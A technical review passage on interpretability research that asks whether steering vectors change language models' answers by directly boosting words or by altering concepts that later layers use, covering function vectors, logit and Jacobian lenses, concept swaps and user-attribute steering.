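The full-vocabulary copies average 32.7%, but this is weak evidence that word boosts explain over half of the effect. An activation in GPT-J has only 4,096 numbers, which the output map turns into about 50,000 word scores. Matching all of those scores exactly would determine the vector almost completely, except for its length, which the model's final rescaling discards. A perfect full-vocabulary copy would therefore be nearly the same vector as the original, so it could succeed even if word boosts did not cause the effect. The 100-word copy is the better control, and a replication should also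 give it the same length as the original vector.

Todd and colleagues give two further arguments, one of which concerns antonyms. If adding a fixed vector a to the embedding of "big" gave "small", then adding it to "small" would have to give "big", and both can hold only if a is zero. So adding a fixed vector to word embeddings can't produce antonyms in both directions, but a single function vector does.

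The other argument depends on which layer the vector is added to. Their vectors worked best in early and middle layers and had almost no effect in late ones. A direct boost to particular words should work at least as well near the output, because fewer later layers could interfere with it. The drop suggests that later layers have to process the vector for it to work, though dose may also contribute. If activations grow with depth in these models, as they do in GPT-2-XL, a vector of fixed length is smaller relative to the activations in a late layer. Researchers use similar arguments about layers for answers that depend on a hidden concept.

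Their experiments in combining vectors may provide stronger evidence. Given a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", GPT-J copied the last item with one vector, copied the first with another, and gave the capital of the first with a third. Adding the "last item" vector to the "first capital" vector and subtracting the "first item" vector produced a vector for the capital of the last country. It was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% when GPT-J had ten examples in its prompt. The capitals of the first and last countries are the same kind of word, so a general boost to capitals would not favor Paris over Rome. The method was unreliable, however, and scored only 7% for antonyms and 6% for French translations.

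### Do vectors that steer well have to be readable?

If a steering vector worked by raising the answer's words directly, the logit lens should show those words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it often doesn't. It tested 12 tasks in six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. Even vectors that gave more than 90% accuracy had top words such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens matched any correct answer to the task.

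Nadaf also applied the lens to the model's unsteered activations and counted how often the right answer was among the ten most likely words. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering passed 10% accuracy while the lens stayed below 10% at every layer. The starkest factual case was naming capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached 88% and the lens never passed 5.6%.

Billa's 2026 results seem to point the other way. For 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, Billa measured the share of prompts for which the lens's top word was the right answer. The share at the best layer predicted how far steering could raise the probability of a target word, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. For telling continents apart, for example, that share was 0.70, and steering added 0.77 to the target's probability in Llama-3.1-8B.

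Part of that correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in two of the models but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in three others. Odd and even numbers are an exception to the pattern. They had a readability of 0.27, but steering barely moved the target because the vector's readout ranked "odd" 13,440th. Gender is another exception, with a readability of 0.50 but little effect on the target. Billa attributes this to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, but that explanation seems incomplete because the probability still had plenty of room to rise.

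The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they steer with different kinds of vector. Billa groups prompts by their answer, so each vector is tied to one word, and steering succeeds if that word becomes more likely as the next token. This test comes close to measuring word insertion directly, so it is unsurprising that a readout of words predicts success. Nadaf's vectors come from tasks, and a single vector must produce Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan, so no fixed list of words identifies the right answer for every prompt.

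Nadaf's capital vector also acts earlier in the model than Billa's late-layer vectors. It worked best around layer 4 of 32, which leaves most of the layers to compute something from it.

The difference in scoring probably explains some of the remaining gap, and it weakens Nadaf's claim about undecodable answers. Nadaf counts steering as successful if the answer appears within the next few tokens, usually five, but the logit lens test covers only the next token. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction. Yet in Llama-3.1-8B, the right capital was among the lens's top ten words in at most 7.8% of cases, even after steering. Either the answer usually came after some other token, or the test used the wrong spelling of the token (without its leading space, for instance).

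The second possibility is worth checking. One of Nadaf's eight templates is "The capital of {X} is", which a model of this size should complete easily, and Billa's lens gave the right next word for 68% of geography prompts in the same model. In another of the ten cases, the task is to give a word's first letter, and a search for one letter in three tokens of text can succeed by chance.

Nadaf did test other explanations. A learned correction for differences between layers made the answer readable in only one of the 14 cases it was tested on. A small neural network trained to find the answer succeeded in 5 of the 10 cases in the main analysis. Nadaf usefully compared it with an identical network trained on shuffled answers. On object colours, the real network put the right answer in its top ten more than 80% of the time, but so did the one trained on shuffled answers, because there are so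 few colours to guess from.

The unreadable vectors are better evidence than the undecodable answers. They suggest that many task vectors don't push the answer's words straight to the output, but the later layers may still just turn such a vector into a word boost. The families may also differ. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering for object colours raised the lens's score from 1.2% to 91.8%, so there the intervention did write readable answers into the activations.

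### Trying the same vector in a related model

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, often backtrack, meaning they stop partway and try another approach. Backtracking frequently begins with "Wait", so a vector that seems to induce it might only make the model write "Wait".

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, and Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it was trained from. A judge model marked where the reasoning model backtracked in 300 chains of thought. Ward and colleagues then ran the base model on the same texts and averaged its layer-10 activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each marked place. They subtracted the overall average to get the steering vector. The early position helps because these activations come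 before the reasoning model writes "Wait".

The logit lens showed no significant push from the layer-10 vector towards tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did push towards those tokens, yet they induced less backtracking. The layer-10 vector also clearly increased backtracking in the reasoning model but produced none in the base model. A direct boost to "Wait" at the output should have made the word more common in both models, so it is unlikely to explain the effect. The vector must act through something the reasoning model learned in its extra training.

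The effect could still be a habit of writing "Wait". Ward and colleagues scored backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", so a boost to those words alone would raise the score. They checked the score against human and model judges and found it acceptable. However, random noise also raised the share of "Wait", though by much less than the vector did, and the direction was present in much ordinary text without backtracking. They studied only one reasoning model. A stronger test would ignore the word and check whether the steered model abandons a wrong approach and reaches a different answer.

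### Extracting the vector in another language or format

A steering vector made from English examples may boost particular English words as well as the concept. If a researcher extracts the vector from French text instead and then steers an English answer, a boost to the French words can't explain an effect on English ones.

Earlier results suggested that function vectors would pass such a test. When Todd and colleagues put a word into ordinary sentences, such as "When I think of x, I usually", their antonym vector still produced the right opposite 46% to 68% of the time, compared with under 3% without the vector. Nadaf's larger study moved vectors between eight phrasings of each task. In Llama-3.1-8B, antonym accuracy stayed at 74%, while English-to-Spanish accuracy fell from 83% to 66%. But Nadaf's phrasings were all in English, and each contained a cue to its task, such as "opposite" or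 "capital", so the vector didn't have to supply the concept.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, from English examples, examples in another language and multiple-choice questions. They used four Llama and Qwen models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In the larger Llama model, the vectors grouped by format rather than by relation.

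Each prompt in the steering test mixed three examples of one relation with two of English-to-French translation and ended with a new word. Without steering, the models tended to translate. After "salty", the larger Llama model gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and only 2% to "sweet".

An antonym vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French examples mainly raised "su" and "dou", which begin "sucré" and "doux", the French for "sweet" and "mild". One from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The bracket is a clear case of word insertion, since it comes from the layout of the extraction prompts and has nothing to do with opposites. The French vector shifted the output toward the wrong language, but the model still applied the idea of an opposite to a new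 word.

Opiełka and colleagues also built a second kind of vector, called a concept vector. They chose the heads whose outputs were most alike when two prompts shared a relation, whatever the format, rather than the heads with the largest effect on the answer. The two sets barely overlap, and in the larger Llama model the top 20 heads from each method had none in common. For "salty", the antonym concept vector added 49 points to "sweet" when it came from English examples, 54 from French and 35 from multiple-choice questions.

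A boost to words from the extraction prompts can't explain that consistency. But the concept vectors had smaller effects overall, and almost none on prompts without examples. The mixed prompts already contained three pairs of opposites, so the vector only had to make the model favor one of two tasks already shown in the prompt. This is good evidence that the vector carries a relation in a form that doesn't depend on one language's words, but weaker evidence that the vector could supply the relation by itself, as a test of unmentioned inferences requires.

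### Cancelling the direct effect

Another approach is to steer in a direction that leaves the next word's probability alone and look for effects further on. The theory behind Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, shows why this is possible. They gave language models long strings of letters from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Someone who sees only the symbols can calculate how probable each hidden state is. Those probabilities form a belief state, η, and the prediction for the next symbol is

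p = ηM

where each row of the matrix M gives one hidden state's probabilities for the next symbol. Different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. If a change δ in the belief satisfies δM = 0, the next-symbol prediction doesn't move at all.

In an invented example, a process is in state A or state B. In either state, the next symbol is equally likely to be F or Q. The symbol after it is always F if the state was A and always Q if it was B. Steering an observer's belief from 90% sure of A to 90% sure of B should therefore leave the prediction for the next symbol unchanged but lower the predicted chance of F for the symbol after it from 90% to 10%. A boost to the next symbol couldn't produce that pattern.

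Balcells and colleagues found that real language models represent such beliefs. Across six models and 40 processes, a linear readout of the activations at the best layer explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the belief state. The activations contained more information about the belief than the next-symbol probabilities could provide, except in one family of processes where the two are equivalent in theory.

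They also intervened on the part of the activations that the readout identified. Patching and steering kept the model's predictions about as accurate as before, whereas inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. This shows that the predictions depend on that part of the activations. But an unrelated belief usually implies a different next symbol too, so worse predictions alone don't distinguish a direct effect on the output from a change in later reasoning. Steering with δM = 0 and scoring the predictions of later symbols is the comparison that helps distinguish them.

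Ordinary text has no known M, but an experimenter can cancel the direct effect on chosen words. In the travel example, let u = W_t − W_s be the difference between the output rows for "Tuesday" and "Friday". Then

v' = v − [(u · v) / (u · u)] u

is the steering vector without its component along u. Because u · v' = 0, the direct push from the previous section is zero, and v' favours neither day before later layers respond to it (again ignoring the final rescaling). The same method extends to a list of words, but not to the whole vocabulary, because its rows cover every dimension of the activation and nothing would remain. If the model still answers "Tuesday", later computation must be responsible. If it stops, the result is ambiguous, because the deleted component may have carried some of the meaning as well.

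### Which rival each control excludes

In the table, a control excludes the rival explanation when steering still has its effect, or clearly outperforms the substitute.

| Control | Rival explanation it can exclude | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bare word embeddings at the same layer and length (Turner and colleagues, without the match in length) | The vector acts like an extra word in the prompt | Earlier layers turned the word into a direction that promotes many related words |
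| A second vector with the same top words (Todd and colleagues) | The vector works by directly raising its most prominent words | Later layers use the original vector to raise other words |
| A readout that doesn't contain the answer's words (Nadaf; Ward and colleagues) | The vector pushes the answer straight to the output | Later layers convert the vector into a word boost |
| The same vector in the base model (Ward and colleagues) | A direct boost that would work in either model | Extra training taught the model to produce the word in response |
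| Extraction from another language or format (Opiełka and colleagues) | The vector carries words or layout from its source texts | The vector raises translations of those words, or selects a task that the prompt already shows |
| Steering with the direct push removed (following the theory in Balcells and colleagues) | The vector directly favours the target answer | Later layers restore the boost through associated words |

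## How does changing an unspoken concept change the answer that depends on it?

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. Neither the prompt nor the answer, "8", contains the word "spider". Two-hop prompts like this one are useful for testing semantic uptake because a researcher can replace the hidden concept with another, such as an ant, and see whether the answer changes to match. If the replacement only made the word "ant" more likely, there would be no clear reason for the answer to change to "6".

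### Emptied beakers and edited people

An early experiment of this type changed a whole implied situation. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used short texts about beakers of coloured liquid. Each text listed every beaker's contents, then gave instructions, such as draining one beaker or pouring it into another. They trained two models, BART and T5, to write the next instruction. In both, an encoder turns the text into vectors and a decoder writes new text from them.

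Li and colleagues then wrote two versions of a text with the same opening. One continues with an instruction to empty the first beaker, the other with an instruction to empty the second. The opening describes the second beaker in the same words in both versions, but the vectors for those words differ because the encoder computes them from the whole text, including the later instruction. They kept the vectors from the first version, except those for the second beaker's description, which they replaced with the ones from the second version. The result should represent two empty beakers, a situation that neither text describes.

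A sensible next instruction then leaves both beakers alone. T5 wrote such an instruction 75.4% of the time with the mixed vectors and BART 57.7%, compared with at most 37.9% and 20.4% with the unmixed vectors. So the models combined two facts that had never appeared together. But vectors that merely made "first" and "second" less likely could score just as well, because the instruction only has to avoid those two beakers. A stricter test would need a situation that calls for a particular action.

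Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, developed a more general method, REMEDI, for writing a fact into the activation of a name. To make John an oboist, they take the model's vector a for "plays the oboe", transform it, and add it to the activation h for "John":

h' = h + Ra + b

The prompt "John went to work at" should then continue with "the concert hall", which shares no words with playing the oboe. However, Hernandez and colleagues trained the matrix R and the vector b to make such target words more likely, so the method is trained to insert words. In one test, GPT-J was given only a first name and chose from 28 occupations. It was right 5% of the time without an edit and 66% of the time with an edit made from a sentence of the person's biography, but the training had rewarded the names of those same occupations.

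Some effects went beyond the trained words. After an edit that changed Leonhard Euler's field from mathematics to opera, GPT-J wrote that he was born in Venice and studied in Rome. But topical association could explain this, because opera and Italy are so often mentioned together.

A larger experiment gave everyday objects new features, such as making an olive metal. The probability of related features changed by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 for random features. Stating the new feature in the prompt changed the probability of related features by only 0.4 points. Because that effect is so small, most of the 7.1-point change more likely came from training on other pairs of related features than from the model's own inferences.

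### The Jacobian lens and the coordinate swap

A cleaner test needs vectors that nobody has trained to produce the answer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, built such vectors for the company's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started with a readout called the Jacobian lens.

Suppose one nudges the activation at some layer and position very slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final-layer activation there and at every later position. For a small nudge the relationship is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes a concept's general effects with whatever that prompt happens to do with the concept. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over a thousand prompts and over many positions:

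J = average of ∂h_final(t') / ∂h(t), over prompts and over positions t and t' ≥ t

Each layer gets its own J. The lens applies it to an activation, followed by the model's usual rescaling and its output map W:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

The result is a ranked list of words, like the one from the logit lens, which is the special case where J changes nothing. The logit lens treats a middle-layer activation as if it were already in the form that the final map takes as input. The Jacobian lens corrects for the changes that later layers usually make, so its lists remain readable at earlier layers. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the method works mainly with single tokens and is most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

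The lens also supplies a direction for every token z in the vocabulary:

v_z = row z of the matrix WJ

Adding v_ant to an activation makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to write "ant" now or later. The definition of v_ant involves only that word, not legs, insects or the number six.

To exchange a source concept s for a target concept t, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each vector an activation contains and then swap the two amounts. If V is the matrix with columns v_s and v_t, and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the two amounts, or coordinates, are

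c = (c_s, c_t) = V⁺h

and the new activation is

h' = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two coordinates. Everything in the activation outside the plane of the two vectors stays as it was. Multiplying out gives a more familiar form:

h' = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

The swap is the ordinary steering rule with the vector v_t − v_s, except that the activation sets the strength. If the spider coordinate is 5 and the ant coordinate is 1, the swap adds 4(v_ant − v_spider). If the model barely represents a spider at that point, the two coordinates are close and the swap adds almost nothing. This matters for interpreting several of the results.

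### Swapping the middle step

On the question about the web-spinning animal, the lens showed "spider" at the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

If steering only inserted a word, "ant" would become a more likely answer, but the model did not answer "ant". A single example about legs is still fairly weak evidence, because "6" is a natural second guess for the number of legs on a small creature. A disturbance that only weakened "8" might also have led the model to answer "6".

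The larger test addresses this problem by using 50 two-hop prompts and picking each target concept at random from the same category as the source. A swap counted as a success if the answer that fits the new concept became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A disturbance with no content of its own would rarely hit the one wrong answer that matches a randomly chosen target, at least where a category allows many answers. (Gurnee and colleagues also found that most of the effect comes from the part of a concept's vector that word directions can express, although this is the smaller part.)

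If each prompt supplied one trial, the smaller model succeeded on eight fewer prompts than each of the other two, which is too small a difference to conclude much about the effect of model size. The success rates also don't show how many of the 30% to 46% of trials that failed kept the old answer and how many produced an unrelated one.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he says there is compelling evidence that these representations act as a working memory for intermediate steps, and he expects the lens to be a useful but limited tool. He also replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, according to the introduction to the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. This helps because outside researchers can't easily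 repeat experiments on Claude's internals.

Three further examples from Gurnee and colleagues give less clear evidence than the two-hop prompts. In one, which concerns planning, the model was given the line "The soldier marched into the night," and completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the intervention also altered the word before the rhyme. "Morning" leads up to "light" well, but "morning light" is also a stock phrase, and a vector that makes "light" more likely may make "morning" more likely by association. A word that suits the new rhyme but doesn't often appear beside it would be better evidence.

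In the second example, the prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping those two for "long" and "longer" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long". This is good evidence that the vectors aren't confined to one language's spelling. But the new answer only translates the swapped-in concept, so by the standards of this test it is a kind of paraphrase.

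The third case is a choice between A and B. The model saw a record of earlier choices that ended in A, learned that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. Swapping the directions for repeating and switching reversed its choice in both the happy and the sad version, so a bias towards one letter can't explain the effect. But the prompt mentions both strategies, so the vector could work by strengthening a word the model has just read, as with a travel question that already describes the coach as cheap. The model would then only have to follow the instruction attached to that word.

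### Does the swapped vector already contain the answer?

The vector for "ant" may overlap with the vector for "6", and the vector for "spider" with the vector for "8". In that case, replacing "spider" with "ant" would also add a little "6" and remove a little "8", and the model could produce the new answer without using the idea of an ant.

Gurnee and colleagues answered this objection by comparing the depths at which two kinds of swap began to work. They swapped either the hidden concepts or the answers themselves, at different ranges of layers. They reasoned that if the concept swap succeeded only because it contained part of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. They concluded that the model represents and uses the hidden concept before it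 has computed the answer.

The comparison counts against the simplest version of the objection, but it has a weakness that comes from the swap formula. At an early layer, the model has probably not yet computed how many legs the animal has, so its coordinates for "8" and "6" will be nearly equal, and swapping them will change almost nothing. The answer swap might therefore fail early because it inserts very little of the answer, even if later layers could have used it.

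Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Say that at an early layer the spider coordinate exceeds the ant coordinate by 5, while the coordinate for "8" exceeds that for "6" by only 0.2. Say also that a tenth of v_6 − v_8 is mixed into v_ant − v_spider. The concept swap then adds

5 × 0.1 = 0.5

units of the difference between the two answers, while the answer swap adds 0.2. The concept swap could take effect first even if its smuggled answer did all the work.

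An arithmetic example suggests that Opus 4.5 computes intermediate results before the final one, as the reply from timing requires. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model answered 49. In the lens's list, 21 reached the top about 71% of the way through the model, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced activations at various layers and found that the same depths mattered for the answer. But the order of the steps doesn't show what else a swapped vector contains.

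A more direct check would be to remove the overlap by subtracting from v_ant − v_spider its component along v_6 − v_8, using the same kind of projection that cancelled the direct push towards "Tuesday". An answer of "6" could not then come from that overlap. The timing argument makes it less likely that the steering vector supplied the answer directly, but doesn't rule it out. The high success rates with random targets are probably stronger evidence against it.

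### One swap and sixteen questions

If later layers use a concept as content, the same swap should change the answers to many questions about it. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts such as "the capital of France is" and made the same swap of France for China in the model's activations each time. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, lists the new answers as "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

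The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four question templates and four concepts for each category. Each of the sixteen templates had twelve ordered pairs of concepts to swap, making 192 trials. The target answer ranked first in 76 trials, or about 40%. Doubling the size of the swap raised this to 101, or about 53%.

Most failures occurred where the model had represented the source concept only weakly before the swap. This is roughly as expected, because the gap between the two coordinates sets the strength of the swap. The gain from doubling that strength suggests that some of the first failures occurred because the swap was too weak. Countries had the strongest initial representations and swapped most reliably, while number words had the weakest and did poorly. To explain the poor results for number words, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may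 handle small integers in some other way, or that its internal concept of a number may not line up with the vector for the number's token.

The country questions are a less demanding test of uptake than they look. "Chinese" shares a stem with "China", so it would fail even a basic vocabulary screen. The other answers would pass, but "Beijing", "Asia" and "yuan" often appear near "China". If a vector made all of these words more likely, the question would be enough to narrow them to the right one, since only one is a capital and only one is a continent. Word association would also help with countries more than with most categories, so it predicts much the same ranking as the strength of the source concept does.

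These prompts also differ from the two-hop prompts in that they name the source concept. The swap therefore has to override a word the model has just read, which makes success harder and perhaps more impressive. A failure could also mean that later layers recovered the original concept from the word "France".

### The same swap can change one answer and leave another alone

Gurnee and colleagues then looked for tasks on which a swap would have no effect. They showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language and asked several questions about it, swapping Spanish for French across the tokens of the question. In a related experiment, the model read text broken into fixed-width lines, and the swap replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties. The table gives one example of each task.

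| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | "Spanish" | "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | "Hola" | "Bonjour" |
| Name the currency before the euro | "Peseta" | "Franc" |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | "Yes" | "Yes" |
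| Give the number of characters in a line | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | "F" | "S" |
| Continue the text with suitable line breaks | Breaks near the right column | Same break point |

Across eight passages and questions like the Spanish one, the swap changed the named language and the answers that depended on it on essentially every trial, but it barely changed the continuation or the check for a change of language. Across eleven passages with fixed line widths, the two answers about the count reliably changed to match the swap, but the line breaks did not.

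"Bonjour" and "Victor Hugo" have the same weakness as "Beijing", since both are closely associated with French. After the swap, the model continued in fluent Spanish, which is some evidence that the swap did not raise French words in general. However, the context strongly favours Spanish at that point, so a modest boost to French words could have gone unnoticed. A separate experiment gives more direct evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues injected the vector for "lightning" while the model read a question about injected thoughts, the model wrote the word when it came to name the thought, and not earlier in its reply, so the vector does not simply force its word into the text at every opportunity.

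The first-letter question may be the best item in the set. The swap works on the vectors for numerals such as "46" and "65", which don't contain the letters F or S. To get from the new count to "S", the model has to combine the count with the spelling of the number word. The prompt doesn't supply that letter, and "S" isn't particularly associated with the numeral 65 outside questions about spelling. Two-digit numbers have only a few possible initials, so more varied targets would make the test stronger.

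Swaps that fail to change an answer are just as informative, because they fail for different reasons. When the model was only continuing text with fixed line widths, number words were essentially absent from the lens. Both coordinates would be close to zero, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange. The model still broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have been using the line's length in some form, and the null result shows that the swap didn't affect that form.

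In the Spanish case, the lens showed the language's name about equally often in all the tasks, including those where the swap had no effect. The concept was therefore present in those tasks, but continuing the passage didn't depend on it in that form. Anthropic compares this to speaking grammatically without thinking about grammar, because the model has had so much practice at continuing text. The position of the swap may also matter, since it covered only the question. The activations on the passage still encoded Spanish, and the model could use them directly as it wrote.

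The position of the swap matters in other experiments too. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes 2026 work by Zahedi and colleagues on two-hop questions about capitals. Each prompt named a city, and the model had to infer its state or country. The lens could detect the unnamed state or country both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city's name redirected the answer more often. An experimenter who tried only the end of the prompt might have concluded that the model made little use of the concept.

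A null result on one task shows only that one intervention, at certain layers and positions, didn't change one behaviour. If Gurnee and colleagues had tested only the continuation of the Spanish text, they would have found no sign that the model used the swapped language. It is therefore wise to test several consequences that the model might reach by different routes, and to check that the steered concept was present where the intervention took place.

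### Swapping the country behind a flag

A picture can also imply a concept without naming it. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text, by showing it a national flag and asking for the country or its capital. For the Canadian flag, the model has to identify Canada before answering "Ottawa".

The researchers first used the coordinate swap from the Claude experiments, exchanging the vectors for "Canada" and "Australia". The model answered "Australia" when asked for the country, but still answered "Ottawa" when asked for the capital. Word insertion would produce this pattern, because it would change the concept's name without changing what the model infers from the concept.

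The researchers suspected that a single word captures too little of a concept that enters through a picture, so they tried larger sets of directions. One kind of set contained other forms of the country's name, such as "Canadian" and translations. Another came from searching the whole vocabulary for the directions that best reconstruct what is distinctive about the model's activation for each flag. For Canada, this search found both "maple" and the country's name. With 25 of these directions per country, the model's answer for the capital changed to "Canberra". Even five per country redirected nearly every capital answer, whereas the broadest set of name forms, with about eight per country, redirected fewer than half.

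The larger sets also required a different operation. A swap exchanges amounts already in the activation, but here the researchers ran the model on both flags with the same question and copied part of one activation into the other:

h' = (h_source − P h_source) + P h_target

The matrix P picks out the part of an activation that the chosen directions can express.

This operation may again copy the answer itself, not just the concept it depends on. By the later layers of the run on the Australian flag, the model has presumably worked out "Canberra", and the researchers copied from every layer of the decoder, the part of the model that produces text. They sensibly excluded the names of capitals when choosing directions, but the remaining directions could still overlap with the one for "Canberra". The plain coordinate swap takes nothing from a second run, so it could not have copied an answer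 this way, and it was the one that failed in the Canadian example. Copying from a run with a different question, such as one about the flag's colours, would help to show whether the answer changed because the concept changed or because the answer was copied.

But copying doesn't always produce the right answer. Copying the name directions alone redirected almost every country answer but far fewer capitals. The wider test used 51 pairs of countries and seven questions, and telephone codes were the hardest to change even with the largest sets. When the researchers replaced Ireland with Tunisia, the capital changed from "Dublin" to "Tunis" and the currency code from "EUR" to "TND", but the internet domain and the calling code were wrong. Longer chains also had mixed results. For example, the answer to the airport question was "SIN" instead of "KIN".

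In one apparent success on a longer chain, the researchers asked the model which administrative division contains the capital of the flag's country. It originally answered "Ottawa, Ontario", and after they replaced Canada with Greece, it answered "Athens, Attica". Because the model wrote the capital first, it could have used "Athens" in its own output to find the region, so the intervention may have directly changed only the capital. Requiring the model to name only the region would have tested both steps.

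The researchers also tested whether the model normally depends on the parts they edited. They replaced the country-related parts of a run on a real flag with those from a run on a plain grey image, and counted the parts as necessary if the model then got the capital wrong. They also put the parts from the real flag into the grey-image run to test whether they were sufficient to bring back the right capital. With 35 directions, this recovered about 85% of the answers, but the same parts were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of cases. Across nine models from three families, the parts were less often necessary in each family's larger models.

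Later layers can therefore use the edited parts to compute a capital, but they usually have enough information elsewhere to do so without them. A successful edit shows that the model can reach an answer through those parts, but it may not rely on them when nobody intervenes.

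## Does changing what the model represents about a user change its advice?

Good advice often depends on things the user's message leaves out, such as how much money they have or what they are trying to achieve. A researcher can change the model's representation of the user, keep the message the same, and see whether the recommendation changes. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They built TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard that shows users what the model has inferred about them and lets them change those inferences.

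### Steering by age, gender, education and class

The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model. Chen and colleagues looked for four user attributes in its activations: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations while playing users with a given attribute, then trained linear probes to predict the attribute from the activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. These weights form a vector, which the researchers used to steer the model at layers 20 to 29 throughout the reply.

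For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as which car brands would suit the user. They steered the model in opposite directions on each question, for example once towards a rich user and once towards a poor one. They then had GPT-4 pick which of the two replies was more targeted at one of those groups. It picked correctly for every question on age and education, 97% of those on socioeconomic status and 93% of those on gender, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

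That is a strong result for a dashboard because people can see that the controls do something. It is a much weaker test of inference, since GPT-4 only had to tell two replies apart and could use any difference between them.

The paper prints pairs of replies to eight of the 120 questions. None of the replies names the user's group, but the wording often reveals it. When asked where to buy clothes, the model wrote of "affordable" clothing, "sales and discounts" and "great deals" if steered towards a poor user, and of "luxury", "high-end" and "exquisite" pieces if steered towards a rich one. The advice differed less than the wording. Both replies recommended second-hand shops, online retailers and local boutiques, though they named different shops.

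The answers to the car question contained even more clues for GPT-4. The rich user got a "Good day to you, sir/madam" and three luxury brands, while the poor user got no brands, only advice to consider factors such as budget and maintenance costs. Adolescents got "Hey there!" and emojis. Some of the questions themselves also hinted at the attribute, such as a request for tips on staying independent "as I age".

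In Chen and colleagues' most interesting example, a user in Los Angeles asks how best to travel to Hawaii. Without steering, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. When they steered it to represent the user as having low socioeconomic status, it responded that no direct flights were available. Making words about poverty more likely doesn't clearly explain that claim, but the claim doesn't follow from the user being poor either. A model that used the attribute sensibly might have recommended a connecting flight if it was cheaper, but it would not have denied that direct flights exist.

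The paper summarises the Hawaii reply instead of quoting it, so it doesn't show whether a word such as "affordable" came first. Similarly, a participant in the user study asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his status towards low, and got eight days. Nobody had predicted either change, so they are better treated as leads than as test results. A more systematic finding is that the model suggested more expensive cars and New York apartments as the researchers steered it more strongly towards a rich user. Even this could come from a boost to "luxury", since luxury brands cost more.

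### Do the probes find a user or a way of talking?

The published accuracies of Chen and colleagues' probes can't establish whether the model represents its user. The probes identified the right attribute 91% to 98% of the time, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a baseline using only the text of the same conversations did about as well. On gender, for example, the baseline reached 92% and the better probe 94%. The accuracies also don't show what the steering vectors contain. If rich users in the training conversations talk about yachts and galas, a vector that separates them from poor users may partly encode that way of talking.

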